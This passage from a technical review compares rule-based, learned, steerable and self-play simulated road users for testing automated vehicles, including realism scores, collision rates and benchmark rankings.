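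Under the 2024 rules, SUMO scored 0.653 for realism with fewer than 100 adjustable settings, while a version of SMART with about 8 million parameters scored 0.751. SUMO scored lower on all three parts, which were motion (0.329 against 0.445), interaction (0.715 against 0.805) and use of the road (0.759 against 0.857). Its closest rollout was 5.83 metres from the recording on average, compared with 1.54 metres for SMART. The guessed routes probably explain part of the gap in distance, since a simulated driver who goes straight on ends up far from a recorded driver who turned.

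Rule-based drivers can still vary. The study draws each driver's speed, preferred gap, reaction time and carelessness at random. In one scene with a light turning yellow, the same car stopped in one rollout and drove through in two others, so a simulator with no learned parameters produced two modes. But apart from preferred speed, which partly follows the recorded driver, the spread of these settings was chosen rather than measured, so the share of simulated drivers who stop is not based on how often real drivers do.

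SUMO's rules also cannot reproduce a driver edging forward to signal an intention, a three-point turn, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk or a cyclist riding against the traffic. Its road networks leave out driveways and car parks, so in the study vehicles there either stay still or continue at their last speed.

Stability is SUMO's better argument, because a rollout of eight seconds gives errors little time to build up. Over 60 seconds, the results were as follows:

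| Simulator | Collision rate | Road-departure rate |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots, later version | 25.07% | 15.26% |

TrafficBots had broken down by then, but SMART had not. SMART's cars left the road almost three times as often as SUMO's and collided slightly less often. The average does not show that in one scene, after 48 seconds, SMART's left-turning cars stopped yielding to oncoming traffic and several collided in the junction. A test vehicle driving through would have encountered a fault in the model rather than the behaviour of real drivers.

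A learned simulator with a fixed random seed draws the same random numbers each time, so a developer can repeat its traffic exactly, as with rule-based traffic. Both kinds of traffic change once the test vehicle behaves differently from the previous run.

SUMO's traffic may be enough to check whether new software can follow a queue, stop at a light and merge. It is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because its developers designed it to be accident-free.

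### Choosing a behaviour instead of waiting for it

A driver who stops halfway appears in 3% of random rollouts. With steerable agents, an engineer can request that driver directly, which saves most of the computation and makes the purpose of the test clear.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, give each road user four settings: safety, staying on the road, low speed and gentle acceleration. They score every recorded driver on each setting and subtract what is normal for that kind of scene, so that a driver on an empty highway does not count as careful just because nothing was nearby. The rescaled scores, plus random noise, form the driver's code, and a network learns to generate movement from it. During training they hide some settings at random, so that an engineer can later fix one and leave the others open.

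To strengthen the effect, the simulator compares the network's output with and without the code:

steered output = 2.5 × output with the code − 1.5 × output without it

If the network would produce 10 without the code and 12 with it, the steered value is 15, well beyond what the code alone would give.

Speed and acceleration responded strongly to their settings, while safety responded less. In an early version, 76% of agents stood still when set to a lower speed, which earned an excellent score on the speed measure. In the final version, agents kept about 95% of the recorded speed. The setting for staying on the road remained unreliable, because it affected the researchers' own training measure but did not reduce actual road departures.

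The model scored 0.7145 for realism under the 2025 rules, compared with about 0.786 for the strongest models without such controls, even though it used a step that picked the best of 128 candidates. In validation tests, about a third of its road users left the road, compared with 17% in the recordings. An engineer can ask for a careful or a fast driver, but not for one that hesitates halfway through a turn, because none of the four settings corresponds to that behaviour.

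Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ECoSim*, steer models that already exist. They freeze SMART or Versatile Behavior Diffusion and insert small added networks, which change each internal value h of the model to

γ × h + β

The engineer can draw a rough path, describe a manoeuvre in words or supply a code computed from another driver's recorded behaviour. Training starts with γ at 1 and β at 0, so the model at first behaves exactly as before and gradually learns to respond to these inputs. About 1% of the available training examples was enough for all three kinds of input.

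Drawing a path for SMART to follow raised its realism score on WOSAC from 0.773 to 0.798. This gain shows only that the model follows instructions, because Chen and colleagues took the paths from the recorded futures that the benchmark scores against. In a more useful experiment, they picked 250 road users, searched the dataset for others in similar surroundings who behaved differently, and transferred that behaviour to the original 250.

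| Control | Requested manoeuvre carried out | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6% |
| Drawn path | 70.6% | 8.4% |
| Code from another driver | 73.9% | 7.7% |
| Text | 69.8% | 5.2% |

Chen and colleagues also transferred rare manoeuvres that SMART had predicted least accurately, such as squeezing into a tight gap or weaving across several lanes. The collision rate was 15.7% when the new surroundings resembled the original ones and 31.8% when the researchers chose the recipient at random. They acknowledge that the model may follow an instruction even when the surrounding traffic makes it unrealistic. Some of these crashes therefore result from the instructions, and a developer would need to separate them from the automated vehicle's own failures.

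With steerable agents, a developer can make simulated drivers behave in a chosen way and measure how often the vehicle fails. The share of real drivers who behave that way can come from another source, such as roadside cameras, so the traffic model doesn't have to reproduce it. If the vehicle fails in 10% of steered runs with the driver who stops halfway, and 3% of real drivers do this, the estimated rate of failures involving this behaviour is 0.3%.

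Estimating a failure rate from steered runs works only if those runs are typical. Suppose the vehicle would fail in 100 of 1,000 runs if the agent always carried out the request, but the agent does not carry it out in 300 of them, mostly where the gap is tight. If 60 of the failures would have occurred in those 300 runs, the remaining 700 contain only 40, and the estimate falls from 10% to 5.7%. Steering also still requires a realistic model, because what the driver does after stopping in the lane, whether reversing, freezing or finishing the turn, has to resemble what people do.

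### Agents that learn from copies of themselves

Simulated road users can be trained with almost no human recordings. In self-play, one network drives every road user in a scene and learns from rewards, so its opponents improve as it does. Gigaflow (2025), the largest such project discussed in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, produced careful, natural-looking driving without human examples. According to the paper, this required nine separately tuned reward terms and deliberate variation of the simulated conditions.

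That paper tests a method that needs fewer resources. The reward is +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This reward alone doesn't specify how to drive, so a car that reaches its goal in reverse gets the same reward as one that drives normally. The researchers therefore first trained a small imitation model on as little as 30 minutes of recorded driving, then penalised the self-play model for departing from it. The penalty is a forward KL divergence, with the imitation model in place of real drivers. Training covered about 63 years of simulated driving and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

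Thirty minutes of human data raised the realism score from 0.680 with pure self-play to 0.725, still below the 0.755 of fine-tuned SMART. More human data did not raise the score further, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the imitation model.

Drivers trained purely by self-play finished their drives in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for those trained with some human data, and they drove through narrow gaps where the others waited. At a left turn, they would probably go first far too often. They also crashed harder, with 23.3% of the collisions they caused involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for drivers trained with human data.

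The case for using self-play agents as test traffic is that they have met so many situations that they stay competent in ones no recording contains. This competence is also a weakness, because human drivers sometimes lose their nerve halfway through a manoeuvre. Self-play gives no extra reward for doing so, so agents don't learn it there, and 30 minutes of recordings are unlikely to include many examples.

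Both SMART and self-play collide far more often than human drivers do. Among copies of itself, SMART collided in 6.1% of cases, and self-play with 30 minutes of human data collided in 0.2%. The Michigan records show three crashes per million miles for human drivers, which is roughly one crash in three million scenes if each scene covers about a tenth of a mile. Even allowing for minor contacts that nobody reports to the police, both simulated rates are far too high for estimating risk without correction.

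Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* to adapt a driving model from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. They generated starting positions and destinations from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, and kept the model close to what it had learned in Boston. The share of drives that reached their destination rose from 42% to over 90%, and realism rose from 0.679 to about 0.765, with no Singaporean driving in the training data.

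Much of what differs between cities seems to follow from the roads, so a developer may not need local recordings to get plausible local traffic. Other differences may not follow from the roads, and the realism score would not show whether simulated drivers in Singapore wait at a left-hand junction as often as real ones do, because it is barely affected by how often drivers yield.

### Whether the agents change the verdict

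These arguments matter largely because a vehicle's test results depend on the traffic around it, as Yan and colleagues' highway experiment and Baidu's agent settings showed.

ReactSim-Bench isolates the effect of the agents by fixing the test vehicle's path in advance. To obtain paths that differ from the recordings, Zhang and colleagues ran a driving model on busy nuPlan scenes, discarded results that were impossible or too close to the original, and checked the rest by hand. The vehicle changes its timing in 937 scenes, its position across the road in 900, and its direction in 799. The table shows how many collisions with the test vehicle the sim agents caused per scene. In the last column, the model that controls the sim agents also drives the test vehicle, as in WOSAC.

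| Sim agents | Test vehicle on a fixed path | Test vehicle driven by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | – |
| CTG, an early diffusion model | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | 0.228 | 0.082 |
| Motion Transformer | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.143 | 0.010 |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.013 |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.010 |

The test vehicle follows the same paths in every row of the middle column, yet total collisions across the benchmark range from about 370 to 2,590. A developer who blamed the software for every collision would be measuring the traffic model. Even the best models hit the test vehicle in about one in seven scenes, although the researchers chose conflicts that a reasonable driver could avoid.

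When SMART drove the test vehicle too, it caused about an eleventh as many collisions. The fixed paths are harder by design, so some of the increase was to be expected. The rest fits the researchers' objection to letting one model control everyone.

More realistic models also did not always react better to the test vehicle. Motion Transformer's paths were farther from the recordings than CTG's, but it caused less than a quarter as many collisions. Fine-tuning SMART with CAT-K improved its realism but not its reactions. The difference of about two collisions in 2,636 scenes is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' description of the reactions as slightly worse. Replanning more than once a second generally improved reactions because agents saw sooner what the test vehicle had done, but slower replanning tends to score better on WOSAC.

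ReactSim-Bench counts collisions, road departures, driving against the traffic and impossible movements, so it does not reward variety. An agent that always gave way smoothly would do very well, while one that stopped halfway through a turn and got in the way, as a real driver might, could lose points. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that agents must react, but does not show whether they must react in several ways.

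The self-play experiments tested the same driving models among replayed human traffic and among copies of themselves, and provided evidence that the choice of traffic can change a ranking.

| Driving model | Collisions it caused in replayed traffic | Collisions among its own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly against replayed traffic | 0.2–0.3% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 0.2% |
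| SMART with CAT-K | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Pure self-play | 2.1% | 1.0% |

SMART looks safer than pure self-play in replayed traffic, but pure self-play looks about six times safer than SMART when each model drives among copies of itself. The model trained against replayed traffic ranks first in replayed traffic, the test that resembles its training, but behind self-play with human data among copies. A developer who trains and tests software among the same sim agents should expect a similarly flattering result.

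The rankings in the last column do not compare models in the same traffic, because each model drives among copies of itself. The order also depends on whether collisions the model did not cause are counted. If every contact in replayed traffic counts, including those where a replayed car hits the model from behind, SMART's rate is 4.4% and pure self-play's is 2.7%, which reverses their order even though the traffic is the same. Neither replay nor self-play has the human mix of behaviours, so the comparison shows that verdicts depend on the surrounding agents, but not that human-like variety gives the right verdict.

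Lin and colleagues put UniMM, a mixture model, into the open-source driving simulator MetaDrive as background traffic for evaluating driving software. This is a step towards testing with varied agents, since it allows a mixture model to be used with software that it does not control. To find out whether the resulting evaluations are better, researchers would need to run the same driving systems among varied agents and among single-behaviour ones, then compare both rankings with the systems' records on the road.

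### What developers say they use

Companies that build automated vehicles combine several of these approaches. Waymo, which created WOSAC to encourage realistic sim agents, also runs tests that don't use traffic statistics. Gong and colleagues cite two examples. In one, Waymo identified potentially hazardous events in the conditions where its vehicles operate and recreated them in simulation. In the other, it reconstructed fatal crashes by hand from police reports.

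*Systematic Benchmarking* lists Waymo's SimulationCity, Waabi World and NVIDIA's simulation tools as industrial systems that learn from driving data. Waabi's researchers contributed to the near-miss generator, which they present as a tool for training and benchmarking. This research proposal does not establish what Waabi relies on to decide that a vehicle is ready.

Baidu's engineers can set agents to be conservative or aggressive and see how the software handles each kind of traffic without simulating the real mixture of the two.
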